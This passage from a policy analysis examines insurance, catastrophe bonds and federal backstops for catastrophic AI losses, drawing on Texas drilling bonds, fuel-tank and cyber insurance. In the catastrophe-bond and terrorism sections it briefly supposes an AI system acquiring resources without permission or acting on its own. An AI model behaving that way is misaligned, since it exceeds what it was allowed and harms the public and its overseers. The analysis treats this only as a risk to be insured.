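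The gap in coverage is much wider for catastrophes. Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer whose model shut down a regional power grid would probably not be covered. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one error. If the limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes at most $5 million in total. An agency's baseline should therefore include almost no insurance for the catastrophe in the example.

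### What happened when Texas made oil drillers post bonds

The best evidence that limited assets make firms less careful, and that a financial requirement can help, comes from businesses much smaller than AI developers. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas law that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. The legislature passed the law in June 2001, and from March 2002 every producer had to post a bond or other financial assurance when it renewed its yearly license. Under section 91.1042 of the Texas Natural Resources Code, the blanket bond is $25,000 for ten wells or fewer, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

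The Railroad Commission, the state regulator, assigns each producer a license renewal month that the producer cannot change, so for a year some firms had bonds while similar firms did not yet need them. This let Boomhower compare the two groups in the same month, when both faced the same oil price. To study firms leaving the industry and environmental harm, he instead compared the periods before and after the change.

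Many small firms left the industry. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, shows the share of producers that left each year. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (bonds required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
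| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Output among the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5 percent when they became subject to the requirement. License renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect on output. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and the rest came from high-cost wells that may have done more harm than good. Small firms gave up good sites as well as bad ones. Among the smallest three-fifths, 12.8 percent of high-quality leases changed hands in the year the requirement began to apply to them, compared with 3.9 percent in a normal year.

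After the change, the number of "orphan" wells left by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3. These are wells whose producer disappeared without sealing them. The state becomes responsible for them, and they can leak into groundwater. Violations of water-protection rules also fell by roughly a quarter. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the whole improvement came from small drillers, while large ones carried on as before. Part of it came from better practices, and part from the departure of firms with the worst records.

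Well blowouts, which are sudden uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. This figure is less certain because about half the blowout records lack a permit number that would link them reliably to an operator. Boomhower therefore used statewide totals. The estimated fall was 51 percent when Louisiana was used as a comparison. Louisiana had no similar jump in departures or fall in orphan wells, so a national shock is an unlikely explanation.

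The bonds were small compared with the harm. Boomhower roughly estimates the damage from one orphan well at $119,900, mostly from the risk to groundwater, so a $25,000 bond for ten wells would cover about a fifth of the damage from one. The requirement probably worked more by making drillers satisfy a bond provider, which would lose money on a careless driller, than by putting the $25,000 at stake. Bond providers checked each driller's finances and safety record, and Shavell expects compulsory insurance to help when insurers make such checks.

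Some firms may have left because bonds were scarce, whatever their safety record. According to the Texas House Research Organization (2003), supporters of a bill to relax the law argued that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price after the September 11, 2001, attacks. Under Circular A-4, the loss of a safe and profitable driller would be a real cost of the requirement.

The law did not end the problem either. Bonds covered only one-sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). By April 2026, Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells (*Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans*, Insurance Journal, 2026). *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the bill for dealing with orphan wells at $202 million, also a record. The backlog might have been larger without the bonds, but their fixed amounts leave most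 of the cost to the public.

### From thousands of drillers to a few developers

The Texas results may apply to frontier AI developers even though the requirement had little effect on large firms, because the relevant measure of size is a firm's assets compared with the harm it can do. "Large" in Texas meant annual revenue above about $1 million. A driller with $1 million could pay for several orphan wells, but a developer with $100 billion could pay for only a tenth of the catastrophe in the example, so in this respect it is more like the small drillers.

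Texas improved in a way that would be harder to repeat with AI. When a small driller left, a richer firm with a better record could take over its wells. If a young AI company left, its customers might move to Alphabet or Meta, which could pay for a bigger accident, but no company could pay for a trillion-dollar one. There are also so few frontier developers that refusing to cover one would remove a large part of the industry. Bond providers could learn from thousands of drillers and frequent small failures, whereas an AI insurer would have a handful of firms and no past catastrophe to study.

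Size also helps protect an oil company from bankruptcy, but it may not protect an AI developer in the same way. Boomhower argues that a firm with many wells is less likely to go bankrupt because the wells fail independently, and income from the good ones covers losses from the bad. But copies of an AI model can all share the same flaw. A developer with a hundred times as many customers may face a hundred times the damage from one failure, so growth need not make it better able to pay.

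Texas also gives the state's claims against an insolvent producer priority over secured lenders. Congress could do the same for victims of an AI catastrophe. In the bankruptcy example above, victims would collect up to $180 billion instead of $100 billion, and the safety measure would save the developer $90 million a year in expected damages. The extra risk would lead lenders to charge more and might encourage them to ask about safety.

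A financial requirement also has to deal with firms that pass their risks to poorer firms. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that low-value wells are especially likely to go to low-value firms, and that wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly sell a risky model to a company with little money. The requirement would therefore have to apply to whoever controls the model, and keep the seller liable if the buyer could not meet it.

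## Whether catastrophic AI losses can be insured

Compulsory insurance can make a developer with limited assets more careful only if an insurer will sell it a policy. Insurers look for risks that meet four conditions. Losses should be independent, so that one policyholder's loss does not make another's more likely. They should be bounded, so that the insurer knows the most it could pay, and measurable, so that it can set a premium. They should also be outside the policyholder's control, because otherwise policyholders could collect by causing losses or neglecting to prevent them.

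The industry has a longer checklist of nine criteria, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, applied it to generative AI in 2025. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that AI failed three of the criteria and clearly passed only one. The paper consistently lists maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information among the failures, but it gives the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another. The assessment covered AI's ordinary business risks as well as extreme ones, and catastrophic losses are harder to insure than ordinary ones.

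### When one event strikes every policyholder

Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. Its expected claims are $1 billion a year. If the losses are independent, three or more firms will suffer one in the same year less than once every 6,000 years on average, and $20 billion of capital is enough to pay every claim in all other years. If the losses instead come from a single event that strikes all 100 firms, with the same 1-in-1,000 yearly chance, expected claims are still $1 billion a year, but the insurer needs $1 trillion in the year the event happens.

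The table also includes a middle case in which the firms rely on five AI models, with 20 firms using each, and a model's failure affects all 20. Investors want an 8 percent annual return on the capital they supply.

| Invented figures | Independent losses | One event strikes 20 firms | One event strikes all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
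| Capital needed | $20 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $1.6 billion | $16 billion | $80 billion |
| Premium per firm | $26 million | $170 million | $810 million |

In the last case, few firms would buy the policy, because each would pay $810 million a year to insure against an expected loss of $10 million.

An insurer with only $20 billion that covered all 100 firms would pay every claim in 999 years out of 1,000. In the other year it would pay two cents on the dollar. Regulators who ask only how often an insurer can pay could miss this problem. European Union rules, for example, require enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, so they don't require enough for an event this rare. If a law required developers to insure against a catastrophe, regulators would have to check that the insurer could pay for one.

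Many businesses now rely on a few foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies build into their products. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, argue that this concentration makes AI losses different from hurricane losses. A hurricane starts outside the insured businesses, and its damage rises with measurable wind speed. A faulty model update could cause errors on the same day at every business that uses the model, and there is no comparable measure of severity. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

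Insuring the developers themselves is difficult for a different reason, because so few of them would share the cost of capital. Suppose five developers each had to carry $200 billion of insurance, the liability cap Trout suggests, and each had an independent 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a claim for the full amount. One pool with $200 billion of capital could cover all five, since two catastrophes in one year would be extremely unlikely. At 8 percent, the capital would cost $16 billion a year, or $3.2 billion per developer, on top of $200 million each in expected claims.

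The safety measure would cut a developer's expected claims by $100 million but would not cut the cost of the capital, because the pool would still have to be able to pay $200 billion. It would therefore lower a $3.4 billion premium by about 3 percent. If the full price of the capital counted as a real cost under Circular A-4, the requirement would cost $16 billion a year and induce safety measures worth at most $2.5 billion. Investors might accept much less than 8 percent, since the pool could hold government bonds and pass on the interest, but even an extra return of 2 percent would cost $4 billion a year.

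### Limits, data and control

An insurer can cap its own losses by writing a limit into the policy, but this leaves victims' losses above the limit uncovered. In the filing for its stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger in such filings, because a warning helps protect them if shareholders sue. But the statement is plausible when the loss might be a trillion dollars.

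Limits work less well when insurers don't know which policies cover AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in conventional policies, where insurers haven't priced it. That estimate comes from Trout and colleagues, who also describe a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses, as a scenario and not a forecast. An insurer with a sensible limit on each of 10,000 policies could still face ruinous losses if one model's failure led to claims on all of them.

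Measuring the risk is harder still. The AI losses listed by CSIS include no catastrophes. They range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger misled by its chatbot to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. For a $10 billion policy, the two expert estimates used earlier, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, imply expected claims of $1 million or $100 million a year.

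*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu 2026) points out that insurers also built a market for cyber risk before they had extensive claims data. But cyberattacks are frequent, so an insurer that charged too little soon found out from its claims. An insurer covering a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk would more likely than not go 600 years without a claim, so it could not use claims to correct its price. It would have to rely on tests of the models and judgments about the developers, which may also be hard to obtain. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate the newest models, because developers restricted access to them and the models had advanced beyond what public tests could measure.

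Whether the loss is outside the policyholder's control depends on who buys the policy. Leung and colleagues think foundation-model failures largely meet this condition, because the businesses using a model do not control its developer. Correlated losses, however, are a bigger problem when insuring these businesses than when insuring developers. The main difficulty with insuring a developer is that it chooses what to train, how long to test and when to release, so a policy that ignored those choices would pay for the developer's carelessness.

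In May 2026 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey wrote that concerns about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", according to CSIS. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risk. Their argument seems reasonable for chatbot errors and data leaks, which resemble losses insurers already handle, but it gives little reason to expect cover for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

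### What developers and their customers can buy

Many US insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes three optional exclusions for general liability policies that ISO introduced in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation, when any of these arises from generative AI. Another removes only the personal and advertising injury cover, and the third applies to policies for a firm's products and completed work. By July, ISO was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

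Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes the same number of exclusions as "in force". But a filing only lets an insurer use the wording, and Bloomberg Law reports a limited rollout so far. AIG filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. The filings are therefore better evidence that insurers want the option to exclude generative AI losses than of how many already do.

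Some insurers have adopted broader exclusions than ISO's. W.R. Berkley's applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer might refuse to pay because the complaint mentioned AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If the power company in the earlier blackout example had such an exclusion, its liability policy might pay the victims nothing.

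Specialist insurers are starting to offer the missing coverage, but their policies are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per policyholder and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re will pay if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Cowbell plans to start selling a policy in January 2027 to small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

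Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, relying on what insurers say publicly. They found no product that covers the combined losses one model's failure could cause across many insurers' customers. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, which found that how widely insurers covered a threat had little to do with how often it occurred. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents, while three covered fraud using faked voices or video, the most frequent recent problem. Insurers seem to have begun with losses they can define in a contract.

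OpenAI has the largest publicly reported cover for a frontier developer's AI risks. The Financial Times put it at up to $300 million in October 2025, and the company may have bought more since. That is a small fraction of the $20 billion that Trout thinks a single company could buy. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered using captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive funded by the developer adds nothing to what victims can collect unless it passes some of the risk to a reinsurer.

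In the shared example, the safety measure saves the developer $50 million. A $300 million policy would add $150,000 a year to that saving, but only if the insurer charged a lower premium because the developer had adopted the measure.

By industry estimates, reinsurers worldwide had a little over $700 billion of capital at the end of 2024. Investors also held about $50 billion of catastrophe bonds, which pay for disasters with money raised from the financial markets. The trillion-dollar loss would use up all of this money, which already backs promises to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and much else. Trout's $200 billion cap would take more than a quarter of it. But OpenAI's $300 million is less than a twentieth of 1 percent, so a shortage of capital does not explain why cover stops so low. Insurers could afford to risk more, but they have held back because they can neither measure the loss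 nor spread it.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers raise cover directly from investors. A bond would work as follows.

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to hold the money.
2. Hedge funds and other investors buy bonds from this company, which keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
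3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which serves the same purpose as an insurance premium.
4. If an event defined in the contract occurs, the company releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money. If no such event occurs before the bond expires, they get it back.

Victims would not have to worry about the insurer going bankrupt, because the money would already be set aside. The arrangement is expensive because each dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral, as in the worst case in the earlier table. A $1 trillion bond would need $1 trillion from investors.

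AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want a further four to six times that amount for taking an uncertain risk. The coupon would then be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 0.5 percent of the $1 trillion loss in the shared example.

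The article gives the 2 percent as an estimate, without deriving it. That is 20 times the 1-in-1,000 chance in the example, so either the bonds would have to cover much more frequent accidents or investors would have to be much more pessimistic. The coupon would include a surcharge based on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent rating of each developer's precautions, so safer developers would pay less. But a developer that pays $10 million a year can save at most $10 million a year by being careful, and the safety measure costs $200 million.

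The trigger, the event that releases the money, is the hardest part to design. If the trigger is a court's award of damages, the bond covers the right losses but perhaps pays years late. A parametric trigger depends on something measurable, such as an AI system obtaining more than a set amount of resources without permission, and can release the money within days. An index trigger depends on the whole industry's AI losses. It avoids disputes over which company was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness across the others. AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it.

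With a fast trigger, a bond's payout may not match the loss, a danger that insurers call basis risk. A bond that pays when a model takes resources without permission would pay nothing for an epidemic that a criminal started with a model's help, but it might pay in full for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which did little damage. The World Bank's 2017 pandemic bonds paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because their terms also required deaths in a second country. Leung and colleagues think nobody has issued AI catastrophe bonds because no accepted trigger exists. A trigger based on withdrawing a faulty model, for instance, may have little connection with how much its users lost.

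Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes do not usually move the stock market, but an AI catastrophe probably would. AI Frontiers replies that investors could offset losses on the bond by also betting against technology shares. It adds that weak demand for the bonds would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Weak demand might equally mean that investors could not estimate the risk or did not trust the bond's payout trigger.

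### A federal backstop in stages

The CSIS paper accepts that private markets may never cover the largest losses, and recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop to pay losses beyond what private insurance and the industry can cover. Its other three proposals aim to make more of the risk insurable first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents. Most reports would be voluntary and anonymous, modeled on pilots' reports of near misses, but reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure would be compulsory. State insurance regulators would meet with federal officials to recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, identify the gaps in coverage they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI. Governments would also license independent verification organizations to check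 AI systems against agreed standards.

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea for these verification organizations, funded the paper. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public license and that state bills bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the firms they check. Those rules remove some conflicts of interest, but a strict verifier could still lose customers to a lenient one.

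The backstop would come last because, CSIS argues, Congress cannot set its terms responsibly without the loss data that the database would supply. The database would probably help insurers price routine errors, but a thousand reports of wrong medical codes would do little to help them estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic. Reports of near misses might help more. If Congress waited for good data on catastrophes, it might not create the backstop until after one had occurred.

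Losses would be paid in layers. Trout and colleagues suggest about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would cover losses beyond both. CSIS wants the statute to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The dispute involved about $1.4 billion and was not settled until January 2024.

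If the industry fund held $20 billion, the government would pay up to $979.5 billion in the trillion-dollar catastrophe, an expected cost of about $980 million a year. CSIS says that if the optimists about insurance are right, the backstop would never trigger and would cost nothing. That may be true of federal spending, but the promise of a backstop can change what people do even if it never pays out.

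If the law freed the developer from liability above the private layers, and five developers shared the industry fund equally, the responsible developer and its insurer would together bear $4.5 billion, whereas the developer would lose $100 billion under ordinary liability. The safety measure would then save them $2.25 million a year, compared with $50 million for the developer under ordinary liability. Developers would also find it easier to raise money for dangerous projects, because the public would subsidize them by carrying nearly all the risk without charge. Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements and rate a government backstop as having the greatest moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays.

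### The terrorism precedent

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, reinsurers withdrew from terrorism risk and many insurers began to exclude it. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage to businesses and commits the government to share the losses. The Act is a useful comparison because terrorism losses, like those from an AI catastrophe, are man-made and hard to predict, and can strike many policyholders at once. The table lists the terms that Congress set in 2019, which run to the end of 2027.

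| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury Secretary must certify an act of terrorism |
| Threshold | Insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million in the year |
| Deductible | Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines |
| Federal share | The government pays 80 percent of claims above the deductible |
| Cap | Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for insured losses above $100 billion a year |

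An insurer that collected $10 billion in these premiums would have a $2 billion deductible. If it then faced $12 billion in claims, it would pay $4 billion and the government $8 billion.

The Act brought terrorism cover back to the market, but its payment rules remain largely untested because Treasury certified no attack in the program's first two decades. As it stands, the Act does not solve the problem of AI catastrophes. It can apply to a cyberattack that Treasury certifies as terrorism, but not to an accident in which a model acted on its own. Its $100 billion cap is also a tenth of the loss in the shared example.

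Copying the terrorism insurance deductible would work badly for AI. Terrorism cover is part of ordinary commercial insurance, so the deductible is a percentage of very large premiums. An insurer that collected $50 million a year for AI cover would have a deductible of only $10 million, after which the government would pay most of the loss. A fixed dollar amount, or one tied to the size of the policies sold, would leave more of the risk with insurers.

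The government charges insurers nothing in advance for its share of terrorism losses. It can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, and must do so for smaller disasters, but the surcharge doesn't depend on how careful a policyholder is. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues regard the program as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. CSIS therefore prefers the layers used in nuclear insurance. A similar subsidy would probably do more harm in AI, because a developer can do much more to make its models safer than the owner of an office building can do to stop a terrorist attack.

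Charging the full price would avoid the subsidy, but nobody knows the price. The two expert estimates imply a fair yearly premium of about $98 million or $9.8 billion for the government's layer. Trout's indemnity fee depends on the same unknown probability. The government could instead pay only after the developer had lost all its reachable assets, which would leave the $50 million incentive unchanged. Victims would then recover far more of their losses, but Circular A-4 treats those payments as transfers. Because developers would have no added incentive to take care, this version of the backstop would add no net benefits from safer development.

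## Whether insurers make the firms they cover safer

Because Circular A-4 treats compensation as a transfer, most of the net benefit of an insurance mandate has to come from insurers preventing accidents or making them less severe. *Regulation by Catastrophe Insurance* (He and Faure) lists five tools for insurers: basing premiums on risk, designing the contract, offering help with prevention, managing claims and refusing to insure. Insurers can also fund safety research, as American car insurers do through an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

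An insured firm may take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. An insurance mandate lowers risk only if the insurer's efforts to make the firm safer outweigh this effect.

Suppose the developer in the shared example must insure the full $1 trillion, and let *t* be the share of any fall in expected claims that the insurer passes on as a lower premium. The safety measure cuts expected claims by $500 million a year, so it saves the developer

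*t* × $500 million.

Without insurance, the measure would save the developer $50 million. Insurance therefore strengthens the incentive only if *t* is above 10 percent, and the developer adopts the $200 million measure only if *t* is at least 40 percent. Under Trout's $200 billion cap, the saving is *t* × $100 million, so insurance strengthens the incentive only if *t* is above 50 percent.

Refusing coverage, by contrast, affects only firms that need the policy. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to a report that CSIS cites. CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". A hospital whose insurer excludes AI may stop using it, but a frontier developer can continue without insurance unless the law or its investors require it.

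### The argument over private regulation

The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that insurance can reduce moral hazard instead of creating it, because insurers give firms a reason to take care and knowledge that many of them lack. Competition should help, since an insurer that prevents more accidents can charge less and win customers.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz call the claim that insurers make the firms they cover safer the "regulation thesis", and they think it is greatly overstated. In their view, most of what insurers do to reduce risk only offsets carelessness that insurance itself encourages. An insurer's inspection of a factory, for example, may leave the public no safer than if the factory had no insurance. They also point to insurers that underpriced risk to gain customers, failed to cooperate with one another, or helped policyholders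 avoid liability through superficial compliance. Abraham is more hopeful that insurers can cover ordinary AI losses, but covering a risk does not necessarily reduce it.

Trout accepts that both sides have real examples and tries to explain when insurance makes firms safer and when it doesn't. He weighs the insurer's efforts to reduce losses against the moral hazard its policy creates. Insurance could not improve on a firm that already took the right amount of care, so insurers can do good only where something else has already distorted the firm's incentives. Trout finds several such distortions in frontier AI.

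| Why a developer may take too little care | What an insurer could do |
|---|---|
| It cannot pay for the worst accidents | Charge for the expected loss in advance |
| Competitors benefit from its safety research without paying | Fund research for all its policyholders |
| One firm's accident would hurt the whole industry's reputation | Hold every firm to a common standard |
| It is racing for market share | Require a minimum level of safety |
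| Its leaders underestimate rare disasters | Make its own estimate and charge for it |

The potential is greatest, Trout argues, for catastrophes that injure strangers, who cannot punish the company as its customers can.

Some of these corrections are only partial. Trout notes that if premiums merely matched expected claims, a developer racing for market share would face the same trade-off between speed and safety as before. An insurer could still set a minimum safety standard by refusing to cover developers that fall below it. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric find that a firm also spends less on care when it is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident, and they favor minimum asset requirements over insurance. Trout replies that a higher asset requirement would push more firms toward failure, while an insurer can impose precautions directly.

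In Trout's framework, whether insurers realize this potential depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. A risk is harder to manage when it changes quickly, when little is known about it, or when an insurer can reduce its losses more cheaply by spending on lawyers than by spending on safety. Frontier AI has these problems, so the distortions are largest where insurers know least. Trout answers that pooling cannot make rare, enormous losses manageable, so insurers can manage them effectively only by studying the danger, monitoring the developer and demanding safeguards. However, insurers can also exclude the risk, and they usually do, which is why he thinks a mandate is needed.

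### What happened when Michigan closed its fuel-tank fund

The best evidence that insurers make the firms they cover safer comes from gas stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of coverage per accident. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds that paid for leaks mostly out of fuel taxes and charged every owner the same small fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, regardless of the tanks' age or condition.

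By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 station owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared accidental fuel releases in the three states before and after Michigan's switch. Nearly all owners used the subsidized fund wherever one existed, so careful and careless owners could not sort themselves into different systems.

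| State | Yearly releases per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly releases per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 60.6% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46.2% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49.0% |

Leaks fell everywhere as owners replaced or closed old tanks to meet federal technical standards. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, or 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this difference prevented about 3,200 leaks and saved $400 million in cleanup costs over eight years.

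Differences in premiums could explain this result. In 1997, one insurer charged $825 a year for a station with three new fiberglass tanks and double-walled pipes, and $3,800 for a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975. Another would not insure the old tanks at all. At the 2004 rates of one large insurer, replacing three 25-year-old tanks saved about $3,300 a year in premiums, while doing the work a year early cost the owner roughly $2,700. About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from sites that closed. The share of sites that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak.

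The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room for a decline. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50, and private insurance would account for about 2,000 avoided leaks, or 27 percent of those that would otherwise have happened. Simple subtraction gives 3,200 avoided leaks, or 37 percent. Using Indiana as the comparison state, though its records are less complete, widens the range to between 23 and 46 percent.

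Michigan also had older tanks, and the December 1998 federal deadline for protecting tanks against corrosion may have affected it more than Illinois. That cannot easily explain why Michigan's leak rate dropped below Illinois's in most years after the change. Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks, but they faced federal fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report one, and a buyer would normally test the site before purchase. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

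The study's baseline is a larger problem for an AI mandate. The study compares private insurance with cheap public insurance sold at a flat price, which probably had severe moral hazard too. It therefore measures what pricing by risk adds to insurance, and its results don't contradict Abraham and Schwarcz. Frontier developers now have almost no insurance against catastrophes, so an agency needs to know how insured firms compare with uninsured ones. Boomhower's study of Texas drillers comes closer to that comparison. The favorable view also has theoretical support. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) find that insurance can lead firms to take efficient care where fines fail because small firms go bankrupt, and where firms ignore orders to manage their risks.

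Tank insurers also had an easier job because they could predict leaks from a tank's age, material and number of walls, and check those predictions against thousands of past leaks.

### What cyber insurers did

Cyber insurance resembles AI insurance more closely, and its record is worse. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defenses worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. They expected insurers, who revise policies every year, to keep up with new threats better than regulators could.

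The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to improve security. Insurers sent long questionnaires that could show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most then set premiums mainly by revenue and industry. In the terms used above, *t* was close to zero, and a company that improved its defenses usually paid the same as before.

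Insurers also lacked data, since companies did not have to report most attacks. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that competition made careful inspection harder because brokers and clients could move to an insurer that asked fewer questions. The Cato Institute expects competition to have the opposite effect. Both effects are possible, but an insurer can reward safer firms only if it can identify them, whereas skipping an inspection is easy and saves money immediately.

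Some cyber insurers reduced their customers' liability instead of the danger of a breach. Legal costs were often the largest direct expense of early data breaches, averaging $1.07 million per breached firm in a 2015 survey. Insurers supplied lawyers to oversee investigations after an attack, and those lawyers sometimes kept findings out of the record so that plaintiffs could not use them. As a result, insurers' own claims files did not always show which defenses the firm had in place.

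Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this history because developers have little reason to publicize failures, AI systems are at least as hard to assess as computer networks, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to study. Their article gives good reasons to expect a small effect, but it does not measure the effect, because it describes insurers' methods and does not compare breaches at insured and uninsured companies.

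### Trout's reply

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) describes cyber insurers as slow to improve. They now scan many customers' systems continuously, helped by cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on some controls that customers must have, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make that control standard. This improvement is relevant to AI, but it came after years of frequent claims, which insurers of AI catastrophes would lack.

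Trout thinks tests can replace some of that experience, because people can cheaply attack a live model to find its weaknesses, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. He adds that nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very little data but estimated the rate of serious accidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. That is evidence that insurers can judge the general level of a rare risk. To reward the safety measure, however, an insurer must also judge how much one developer's precautions change that risk. This requires access to the newest models, which Gallagher Re found insurers lacked.

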